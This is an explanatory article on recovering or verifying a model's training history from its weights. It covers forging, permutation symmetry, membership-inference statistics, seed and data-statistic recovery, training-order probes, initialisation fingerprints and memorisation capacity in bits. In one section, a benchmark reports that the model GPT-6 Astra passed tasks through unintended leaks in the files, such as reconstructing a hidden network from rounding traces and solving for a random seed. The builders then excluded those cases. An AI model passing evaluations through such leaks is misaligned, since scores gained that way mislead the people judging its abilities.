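# Reconstructing or verifying a model's training history from its weights

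## What a training history is and who can inspect it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next, and different weights would give different probabilities. Developers start with random weights and run a program that adjusts them all slightly, many thousands of times, so that the function does better on a set of examples. A model's training history is everything that produced its final weights: the starting weights, the data, the order of the data, the settings and the updates.

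Outsiders want to know this history for different reasons. A writer may suspect that a developer used a particular book. A company that publishes weights under a licence may suspect that a rival's model descends from its own. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers governments that have agreed on limits for training and need to check one another's compliance. Some outsiders must reconstruct the history from the model without the developer's help. Others have the developer's account and need to verify it. In the second case, researchers call the party that claims a training history the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier.

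### One update, worked through

Write θ(t) for the whole list of weights after t updates. In the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, the next list is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(θ(t), batch)

The batch is a small group of training examples, and the loss measures how wrong the model's outputs on them are. The gradient g gives, for each weight, the rate at which the average loss rises as that weight rises, so subtracting g from the weights lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

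Suppose a model has only two weights and predicts a target as w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights are 1, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for one example is then the error (prediction minus target) times the inputs.

Suppose the batch holds inputs (1, 0) with target 3 and inputs (0, 1) with target 0. The model predicts 1 both times. The errors are −2 and 1, the gradients are (−2, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (−1, 0.5). The weights move from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.95).

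Suppose the batch holds inputs (1, 1) with target 2.5 and (1, −1) with target 1.5. The predictions are 2 and 0, so the errors are −0.5 and −1.5, and the gradients are (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Their average is again (−1, 0.5), so the weights again move to (1.1, 0.95).

The two batches share no example. Someone who knew the learning rate and the weights before and after the step still could not tell which batch the developer used, because the step fixes only two numbers and a batch of this size contains six. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make the general point that an update depends only on an average over the batch, so different batches can give arbitrarily similar updates. A large model's gradient has billions of entries, so a match is very unlikely to occur by accident. These researchers use the term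 "forging" for the problem of whether a developer could produce one on purpose.

### The parts of the history

Shavit describes a snapshot of the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings, the random seed and the sequence of data. The seed is the number the training program uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights and often the data order. It can greatly affect how well the trained model predicts text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs of a small language model that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

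The result is only "nearly" deterministic because the hardware introduces tiny numerical differences between chips and between runs. These accumulate, so two repetitions of the same updates gradually drift apart. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore allows the record of settings to include details of the hardware and software, along with the choice of model, loss function and seeds.

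Most developers also use a more elaborate update rule than the plain one. Adam, a common optimiser, uses running averages of past gradients to compute each step. These averages, called the optimiser state, affect later updates but are not part of the weights, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment) may not be enough to resume a run exactly.

Training happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes three steps of base training, which drew on pools of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, 2 trillion tokens of specialised material, and 640 billion tokens for handling long documents. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and follows instructions. Other developers often fine-tune the resulting model, which means training it further from its existing weights, and the new model inherits the old one's entire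 history.

A model's training history raises four separate questions: which data the developer used, in what order, which earlier model the training started from, and how the training was run. Answering one may leave the others open. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. This definition is sensible for studying ancestry but doesn't help identify the training data. Questions about how the training was run include the total computation used and the share of updates devoted to reinforcement learning (training by reward). Shavit lists both among the things a regulator might want to check.

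### Different weights, same function

A further complication is that different lists of weights can define the same function. A network's hidden units compute intermediate values between input and output. For example, a small network with two hidden units might compute 3·r(2x) + 5·r(7x), where r leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weights going into the hidden units are (2, 7) and those coming out are (3, 5). Swapping the units changes these lists to (7, 2) and (5, 3), but the function stays the same because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter.

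This is permutation symmetry, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). If W1 and W2 are the two layers of weights and P is any reordering of the hidden units, then W2·r(W1·x) = (W2·P⁻¹)·r(P·W1·x). Rescaling can also leave every output unchanged, as when the 2 in the example is doubled and the 3 is halved. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the number of reorderings for a simple layered network is at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths, or about 13 trillion for two hidden layers of ten units each.

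Someone who copies a model can reorder its units so that the weights look unrelated to the original while every output stays the same. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, so a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's arrangement, whereas there is no reason for two models trained from different seeds to share one. The arrangement is therefore rather useful for tracing a model's origin, even though it has no bearing on what the model does.

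### What an examiner may hold

What an examiner can learn about a model's training history depends first on what they can access. With outputs only, they can send inputs to the model and study the replies. With the final weights, they can also compute an exact loss on any chosen document or compare the weights directly with those of other models. Several checkpoints can provide evidence of when the model trained on particular data. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues found that the model's advantage on a stretch of training data was on average largest at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch. With a full training transcript, meaning data, settings and checkpoints together, an examiner can replay selected training steps and compare the results with the record.

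However, a transcript is still only a claim. Choi and colleagues note that a dishonest prover could declare that the run started at the final weights, which would leave no training to account for.

The usual labels for access can mean different things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of "white-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the term to weights, architecture and internal activity, and puts training data under "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that access is often partial, with weights but no data, or logs but no prompts. It is therefore safer to name the objects available than to rely on the labels.

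Outside evaluators of the leading companies' models usually have access near the bottom of this scale. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rarely if ever receive training data or access to model internals. Some open projects are at the other end. The *Olmo 3* developers published all their intermediate checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with 386 full training states, the data order and the code, so anyone can resume a run at a released state or regenerate the data used at any step.

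### How to judge a test

Whatever material the examiner has, the result is usually a score, and someone has to decide whether that score is surprising. The standard method is to state a null hypothesis, which is the ordinary explanation the test tries to rule out, and then compute a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

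Zhu and colleagues use permutation symmetry to test the null hypothesis that two models have independent random starts. They repeatedly shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and measure how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. If the null hypothesis holds, and training treated all hidden units alike, the original arrangement is equivalent to another random shuffle. With 99 shuffles, the original then has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar of the hundred, so that result gives a p-value of 0.01. A large p-value is much less conclusive, because the test would probably miss the connection if someone fine-tuned the second model from the first and then shuffled its units.

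If an examiner declares a positive whenever the p-value is 0.01 or lower, the test has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives that the test catches. Raising the p-value threshold increases the true-positive rate but also the false-positive rate. The AUC summarizes this trade-off as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

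AUC can hide how well a test performs at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) studied membership inference, which means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. On one set of image classifiers, a crude test that applied a single threshold to every image had an AUC of 0.60. A more refined test, which compared the model's confidence on each image with that of reference models trained without it, had an AUC of 0.56. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the refined test identified 3.3% of the training images, while the crude one identified 0.1%, no better than chance. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

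Even a test with a low false-positive rate can mislead when few of the documents tested were in the training data. If an examiner runs a test on 100,000 such documents, and it catches half of all members with a false-positive rate of 1%, it will also wrongly flag about 1,000 documents.

| Members among the documents | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
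| 50,000 (50%) | 25,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 50 | 999 | 5% |

The test is identical in every row. With 1,000 members, even a test that caught all of them would be right only about half the time it raised a flag. The last column is the precision. If p is the share of members among the candidates, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

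precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a precision-based measure for cases where the numbers of members and non-members are very unequal. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticizes papers on membership inference for continuing, with rare exceptions, to report results for equal numbers of each.

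Experimental results support this worry. Jebreel and Sánchez set their thresholds on reference models, as an outsider would have to, and applied them to classifiers trained with normal precautions against overfitting (fitting the training examples much better than new ones). They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. Precision averaged 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when one in a hundred was, with wide variation between models. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) ask for precision of at least 95% when a tenth are members. No test with a 1% false-positive rate can reach that, because even if it caught every member, the formula would give a precision of only 92%.

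The right value of p depends on the dispute. It may be high for a famous web page that most crawls include and very low for a private letter, and it cannot be determined from the model.

### Three views of the evidence

Researchers disagree about how far a model's training history can be reconstructed or verified from its weights. Their positions fall roughly into three views about evidence, and one person can hold more than one of them.

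- Trained weights keep a readable record of their history. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, for instance, report that the language model GPT-6 Astra worked out how colour values in a network's training photographs vary together, using only numbers stored with the network.
- Weights hold too little information to single out one history, a view that can draw on the estimate by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight.
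- Trustworthy evidence has to come from records made during training, which a verifier can then replay in part; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects such partial re-running to confirm practically all properties of a run.

Hengrui Jia has contributed to both sides of this debate, as lead author on the original proposal for proof-of-learning, a scheme for logging and replaying training, and as a co-author on Thudi and colleagues' argument that different data can lead to the same weights.

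## The view that trained weights keep a readable record

Training updates the weights to reduce the loss, so a trace of the training process that doesn't affect the loss can stay in them. The best evidence that a training history is readable comes from experiments that recovered parts of one: the seed, statistics of the data, the size of the data set and the order of training.

### Recovering the seed

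The most exact recovery happened by accident, in a benchmark built by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani. A language model receives the weights of small networks and has to repair, edit or interpret them. It may write programs but may not train anything. In early versions of some tasks, the networks' starting weights came from the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator, with a 32-bit seed, and training had left some of those weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra tried to work out the seed on 25 instances and succeeded on 15.

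In one of these it solved for the generator's whole internal state. The Mersenne Twister holds 624 numbers of 32 bits each, or 19,968 bits. Every bit it puts out is a sum of some of those bits, keeping only whether the sum is odd or even, so a known output bit gives one linear equation. The training program turned each output z into a starting weight w by the rule

w = b·(2u − 1), where u = (z mod 2²⁴) / 2²⁴

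and b is a constant that depends on the size of the layer. Anyone who knows b can get u from an unchanged weight, and u gives the last 24 bits of z. Each unchanged weight therefore supplies 24 equations, and 833 of them supply 833 × 24 = 19,992, which is 24 more than the number of unknown bits.

That is still not quite enough, because the equations overlap and some bits of the state hardly affect the output. But the generator's update rule adds 31 relations, and the combined system had exactly one solution. The generator's steps are reversible, so GPT-6 Astra could run them backwards to the seed and regenerate all the starting weights. On other instances it tried seeds one after another. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and in two cases it found the right one after 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion trials.

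Someone with the code and data as well as the seed could try to repeat the run. But the seed carries no information about the data, and the calculation depends on weights that training did not change.

A different set of files exposed an earlier version of a network. The builders had damaged a classifier by training it further on mislabelled photographs, and GPT-6 Astra had to judge which of ten proposed repairs would work. The healthy network was hidden, but the builders had made repairs by moving the damaged weights a fraction of the way towards the healthy ones, and had saved the results with more digits than the healthy network used.

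Suppose the healthy network's weights have two decimal places. One weight is 0.37 in the healthy network and 0.25 in the damaged one, and the repair moves it 0.925 of the way back, to 0.361. An examiner who guesses the fraction 0.925 calculates 0.25 + 0.111/0.925 = 0.37, which has two decimals. A guess of 0.9 gives 0.3733..., which doesn't. One weight proves little, but a case that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined had 1,548, and at the right fraction almost all of them came out at the expected precision. GPT-6 Astra recovered the healthy network this way in 61 of 110 instances.

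On another instance, GPT-6 Astra used weights that had received no gradient. Only weight decay had changed them, shrinking each weight at every step by multiplying it by 0.9999995. GPT-6 Astra reversed this by dividing by the same factor once for each of the 392 steps.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani treated these routes as leaks and excluded the affected instances from the scores. After they rebuilt the files, GPT-6 Astra's passes on one task, naming a classifier's shuffled outputs, fell from four of five to none. The leaks are real evidence for someone investigating a model's history, but they depend on how the developer generated and saved the files. The rounding method also needed the proposed repairs, so it did not recover history from the final weights alone.

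### Statistics of the training data

Some networks store facts about their training data by design. A batch normalisation layer rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance of that output over the training data, and the model file keeps both numbers.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani give a small example of what can follow from this. Suppose the inputs are the red and green values of a pixel, and three units compute red, green, and red plus green. The file stores the variances 4, 1 and 7 for them. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together), so

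4 + 1 + 2·cov(red, green) = 7

and the covariance is 1. The correlation is then 1/√(4·1) = 0.5. Someone who has never seen a training image now knows that red and green tended to rise together, and can use this to fill in missing data. If only the red value is available, the best straight-line guess for green is its mean plus 0.25 times the amount by which red exceeds its own mean. This guess reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.75.

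A unit with input weights a stores the variance aᵀCa, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is a linear equation in the entries of C. With d inputs, C has d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, which can all be determined from enough sufficiently different units. In one classifier of pet photographs, each first-layer unit read a block of four pixels with three colour values each, so d was 12, and the layer had 96 units to determine 78 unknowns. GPT-6 Astra solved the equations and used the result to adapt the classifier to photographs missing 3 to 7 of every 12 colour values. Astra passed 49 of 50 instances of this task without receiving a photograph.

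The calculation assumes only that the stored numbers are accurate averages, not that the data follow any particular distribution. When the first layer supplies too few equations, an examiner has to assume more. In the hardest version of a related task, the first layer left at least 56 of 78 entries undetermined. The task description specified that the inputs were Gaussian (followed a bell curve), and GPT-6 Astra used variances from the second layer to determine the rest.

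Developers can merge the normalisation into the neighbouring weights before release, which removes the stored means and variances but leaves some traces of them. Each unit's new bias (a constant added to its output) equals an original shift minus the unit's weights times the average input. If the original shifts were all about the same, a regression of the biases on the weights recovers the average colour of the training photographs. GPT-6 Astra obtained (0.475, 0.435, 0.389) for one network, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an estimate, because that network's original shifts were only roughly equal.

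Averages like these are far from enough to reconstruct a photograph, because countless sets of images share the same mean and covariance. They are more useful for refuting a claim about the training data. If a developer names a data set whose colour statistics clearly differ from the stored ones, something in the developer's account is wrong.

Most current language models can't be examined this way because their files don't contain an average over the training data. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), these models typically use a kind of normalisation that rescales each internal vector by its own size, which doesn't require such an average.

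### How much data

The amount of data can affect the size of the weights. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, studied versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to each weight matrix. The correction acts in only a few independent directions, and a number called a singular value gives its strength in each. Smaller fine-tuning sets produced larger singular values, which the researchers attribute to faster overfitting when there are only a few images.

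To turn this into a test, they fine-tuned reference models on 15 collections of images at each of several sizes. For each layer of a new model, they found the reference layer with the most similar singular values and noted the size of its training set. They predicted the size that came up most often across layers. They also tried a simpler version that used only one number per matrix, its overall magnitude.

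| Possible numbers of images | Correct, using singular values | Correct, using magnitude only | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 65% | 17% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 85% | 17% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 87% | 20% |

In the first row, the average error was 0.36 images. Accuracy is higher further down, probably because the options are more widely spaced. The test can only output sizes that have trained reference models, so it would give a wrong answer for a set of 37 images.

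Accuracy also depends on the training recipe. In the middle row, it fell by about 4 points when the models had different random seeds instead of a shared one. It fell from 86% to 60% when Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the training pictures, a routine way to enlarge a small data set. They suggest extending the idea to the much larger data sets used in pre-training but did not test it there.

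### In what order

The order of training leaves a trace in how a network processes an input, even if no single weight records it. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced every name with a random string so that the model could not draw on its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, with five passes over each.

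The researchers then asked the model about the same people, using wording not used in fine-tuning, and recorded its activations, the intermediate values computed while answering. They averaged the activations for each group, giving six points in a high-dimensional space. When projected onto a suitable plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the exact order of training. Four separate runs with different data gave nearly parallel lines. The researchers think the direction may already have existed in the original model.

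Because averages can line up even when individual cases overlap heavily, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell people in the first group from people in the last. It was right more than 90% of the time on people it had not seen. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels.

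The researchers also tested what the direction measures. When they trained the model on an earlier group again, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction does not measure when the model first saw a group. But giving one group 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that end, so an examiner could mistake heavy training for late training. Repeating a group also sometimes reversed the order of the others.

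After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the model had seen every group equally recently. The probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time, so recency alone can't explain its accuracy. The researchers suggest that gradient descent puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

Choi and colleagues had found a related recency effect by comparing checkpoints, and such effects can also help test a model's ancestry. Here the final model was enough, but the probe still needed examples whose place in the training order was known. A direction calculated from only the last two groups also put the earlier four in the right order, so an examiner who could fine-tune a model might add two stages and use the resulting direction to date older material. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility for pre-training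 data but do not test it.

### Whether the starting weights leave a fingerprint

When training has altered every weight, the seed calculation no longer works, and an examiner can only look for a statistical resemblance between the final network and a proposed starting point. Li and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, favour certain tokens even before training, and that the favoured token depends on the seed. They fed random sequences of tokens to untrained networks. A network of 1.2 billion weights started from seed 42 predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, for 6.35% of the longest sequences. With seed 43, it predicted a different token for 10.2% of them.

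This is partly because common activation functions treat positive and negative values differently, which pushes the internal values for all inputs towards one shared direction that depends on the random weights. The attention layers average over tokens, which cancels differences between them and makes the shared direction stand out more.

The researchers' test for a common origin, SeedPrint, compares two models as follows.

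1. Feed both models the same random inputs and find the output dimensions with the highest average values in each.
2. Keep the dimensions that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these, calculate how closely the two models' responses rise and fall together across the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with the ones that two tables of random numbers would give, and report a p-value.

Four small models were trained from different seeds on the same data, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Four mismatched pairs gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.43, above the threshold of 0.01. The correlations are small, and the test detects them by pooling many dimensions and inputs. Someone has to supply candidate starting weights because the test doesn't recover the seed, so the method is better suited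 to checking a developer's claim than to investigating a model without any candidates.

The signal weakens with further training. For three models fine-tuned from Llama 2 on up to 1.8 billion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁰. It rose to 0.0005 for a model trained further on 48 billion tokens and 0.002 for one trained further on 500 billion. But each model was compared with the finished Llama 2, so it shared all of Llama 2's pre-training as well as its random initialization. The results are therefore better evidence of whether one model descends from another than of how long a random initialization stays detectable.

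Generated text gives a fainter signal. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained sets of three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained a classifier to tell which of the three had written a text. The classifier was right 46% of the time when the models differed in starting weights and data order, and 40% when they differed only in starting weights, compared with 33% for guessing. The models became harder to tell apart in longer runs of up to a trillion tokens.

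A small example shows why a starting point might survive training, and what could erase it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that predicts a·b·x, where a and b are its two weights. With x = 1 and a target of 56, the loss is (ab − 56)². If the training steps are very small, a² and b² both change at the rate −4(ab − 56)ab, so the difference a² − b² stays constant.

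Suppose training starts at a = 4 and b = 1. The difference a² − b² is 15, so the weights must end at 8 and 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 and 64 − 49 = 15. If training starts at 2 and 2, the difference is zero and both weights end at about 7.48. The two models make identical predictions before and after training, but their final weights still show that they started in different places. Weight decay gradually erases this record by shrinking the difference by the factor e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Once λt reaches 2.3, about 1% of the difference is left.

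Das and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers. They varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 barely changed the gap. Adam and two other optimisers cut it to between 4 and 5 points, and a well-tuned standard setup with a higher learning rate and weight decay eliminated it. Das and colleagues conclude that initialisation shouldn't be expected to leave a lasting fingerprint under modern training.

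This is a serious objection, though it doesn't directly contradict the SeedPrint results. The classifier experiments varied only the scale of the starting weights and judged its effect mainly by accuracy. Two networks can be equally accurate and still differ in a seed-specific way, much as (8, 7) and (7.48, 7.48) are different pairs with almost the same product. The experiments do show that how long a trace lasts depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the weight decay. A match is therefore evidence about a model's origin, but the absence of one could mean either that the model started from different weights or that training erased the trace.

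### Small networks and imperfect readers

The most detailed recoveries come from very small networks. The pet classifier with the 78 unknowns has about 390,000 stored numbers, and a language model with a billion weights is more than 2,500 times as large. Size matters less for the seed calculation, which would need roughly the same number of untouched weights in a network of any size if the developer used the same kind of generator. But the benchmark doesn't show that any large language model has untouched weights.

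Reading a network that learned from data also differs from reading one that someone constructed by hand. GPT-6 Astra passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 69% of those in which the answer depended on how the network behaves on real data that GPT-6 Astra had not seen. In one group of tasks, which bears directly on training history, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani trained ten healthy classifiers further on photographs with wrong labels, and GPT-6 Astra had to undo the damage. The earlier state became harder to recover as the new training accumulated. GPT-6 Astra repaired five of the ten classifiers after half a round of this training, four after one round, two after two rounds, and one after either four or eight rounds.

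Some failures, however, came more from the model reading the weights than from the weights themselves. In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to merge two networks that came from the same base model, which required identifying the units the networks actually used. It judged units by their response to artificial images, but the builders had trained the idle units to respond to such images. It passed 12 of 30 attempts. Two rules of 15 and 30 lines solved 29 by keeping the units whose weights retraining had changed most, a clear trace that GPT-6 Astra had overlooked.

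Newer models are also much better at reading weights. On 30 of the instances that were hardest for GPT-6 Astra, that model passed 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Of the eight models tested, only GPT-6.2 Astra repaired the classifiers trained on wrong labels. To pass, a repair has to restore the earlier network's accuracy to within a few points, but not its exact weights. Enough of the earlier state had evidently survived to make that possible.

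## The view that weights hold too little to identify their history

Most of the recoveries described so far involved small networks, or facts that take few bits to state, such as a 32-bit seed. This is generally to be expected, because a large language model's training data is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the model file. Better tools can extract more of the information in the weights, but they can't extract more than the weights contain.

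### The limit in bits

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a token drawn at random from 2,048 equally likely ones has 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. H(data | weights) is the uncertainty about the data that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the weights. The mutual information is the difference the weights make:

I(data; weights) = H(data) − H(data | weights)

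Suppose the data are three fair coin tosses, or 3 bits, and the "model" stores only the number of heads. If the number is 0 or 3, an examiner can recover every toss. If it is 1 or 2, three sequences remain possible, which leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A count of 1 or 2 occurs three-quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits and the mutual information between the model and the data is 1.81 bits.

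Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(weights) − H(weights | data). The last term can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(weights). A list of N weights with b stored bits each can take at most 2^(bN) different values, and entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible values. Therefore

I(data; weights) ≤ H(weights) ≤ b·N

In the coin example, the number of heads takes 2 bits to store, and 1.81 is indeed less than 2.

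The argument holds for any architecture or training method, however skilled the examiner is, and even if the examiner already knows the seed and the settings. If the developer was equally likely to have used any of 2^K data sets, the chance of naming the right one from the weights alone is at most 2^(bN − K), because an examiner can name only one data set for each possible list of weights. When K is much larger than bN, the chance is practically zero. Counting doesn't establish whether forging is feasible in practice.

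### Measuring what training stores

Developers often store weights with 16 bits each, but training may use only part of that space. Morris and colleagues set out to measure how much. The main difficulty is that a model can predict a text well without having memorised it. A model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have stored the answer or may have learned to multiply. They therefore define unintended memorisation as the information the weights add about a particular data set for someone who already knows the general process that produced it:

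H(data | process) − H(data | process, weights)

Random strings remove the difficulty because they have no general pattern to learn. Each string in the main experiments had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives a string probability p, a standard compression method can encode the string in about −log₂p bits. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the string takes 64 bits instead of 704, and the model has memorised 640 bits. Morris and colleagues add these savings over all strings. They prove that, for independently drawn examples, the sum of the information about each one can't exceed the information about the whole data set, which can't exceed H(weights).

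They trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights for a million steps each. The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off, at about 25 million for a model with 6.86 million weights. Across models, the limit was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so doubling the precision added little capacity. On real text, memorisation first rose with the amount of data and then fell, apparently because the models replaced details of individual texts with patterns that applied to many.

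The plateau is a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. The method also counts only information that improves the model's predictions, so it excludes traces that leave every output unchanged, such as the arrangement of the hidden units. An examiner who holds the weights could therefore read more than the plateau indicates, and the guaranteed limit is still the number of stored bits.

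### Why the estimates differ

Other experiments give estimates from below 1 to nearly 4 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, used random facts, each linking two entities. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string method on whole models and on LoRA adapters.

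| Experiment | What the models had to store | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Random strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

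The results differ partly because the experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count the facts in a biography but not its wording. Each invented person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and the employer determines the city of work. These choices come to about 47 bits, even though the biography is six sentences long. The model also has to learn English sentences, which this count leaves out. It stores facts it can use to answer new questions, so finding a fact in the model doesn't show which document it came from.

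How much a model stores also depends on how often each fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight when trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. In one experiment where useful facts made up an eighth of the training tokens and the rest was junk, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, even with 100 repetitions of each useful fact. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

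Song and Ye's figure is probably low because of their set-up. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights and were trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and strong weight decay, both of which discourage memorisation. They also counted only the examples' labels, about 6.8 bits each, and not the information the model needed to tell the random inputs apart. They wanted a capacity figure for their own kind of model so that they could study when such models start to generalise, and they say it isn't an upper limit for the architecture.

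Longer training raises the estimates. Tan and colleagues' whole-model estimate was 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and it was still rising slowly. A seemingly minor restriction can also lower the estimates a great deal. An adapter on a frozen, randomly initialised network stored 0.71 bits per weight, apparently because the network couldn't make confident enough predictions. The same adapter stored 3.23 when it had one extra trainable number to scale the outputs.

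Basareh and colleagues challenge the earlier measurements most directly. They argue that previous researchers trained their models too little and tried too narrow a range of training settings. They searched a wider range, showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest network that could recall every fact. The number of facts a network could recall grew exponentially with its width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token.

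This result is consistent with a fixed number of bits per weight if the embedding table is counted as part of the network. A transformer's embedding table holds a separate list of numbers for every token, and in these experiments every entity was a token. The largest data set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. To store all of them, the 4,617 weights outside the table would have had to hold about 150 bits each, which is impossible for a number of at most 32 bits. The table had about 316,000 more weights, and including them gives 2.2 bits per weight. The finding is useful for choosing a network's shape, but it doesn't change the overall limit.

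All these models were small by current standards. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives indirect evidence that storage still depends on size in large models. Li asked 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, about obscure facts that are hard to work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not answer detectably more of these questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. Li uses the relationship between accuracy and size to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models to within about a factor of three.

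### How much is left for each token

Suppose a model has one billion weights and its developer trained it on 4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 billion bits, or

3.6 × 10⁹ / (4 × 10¹²) = 0.0009 bits per token

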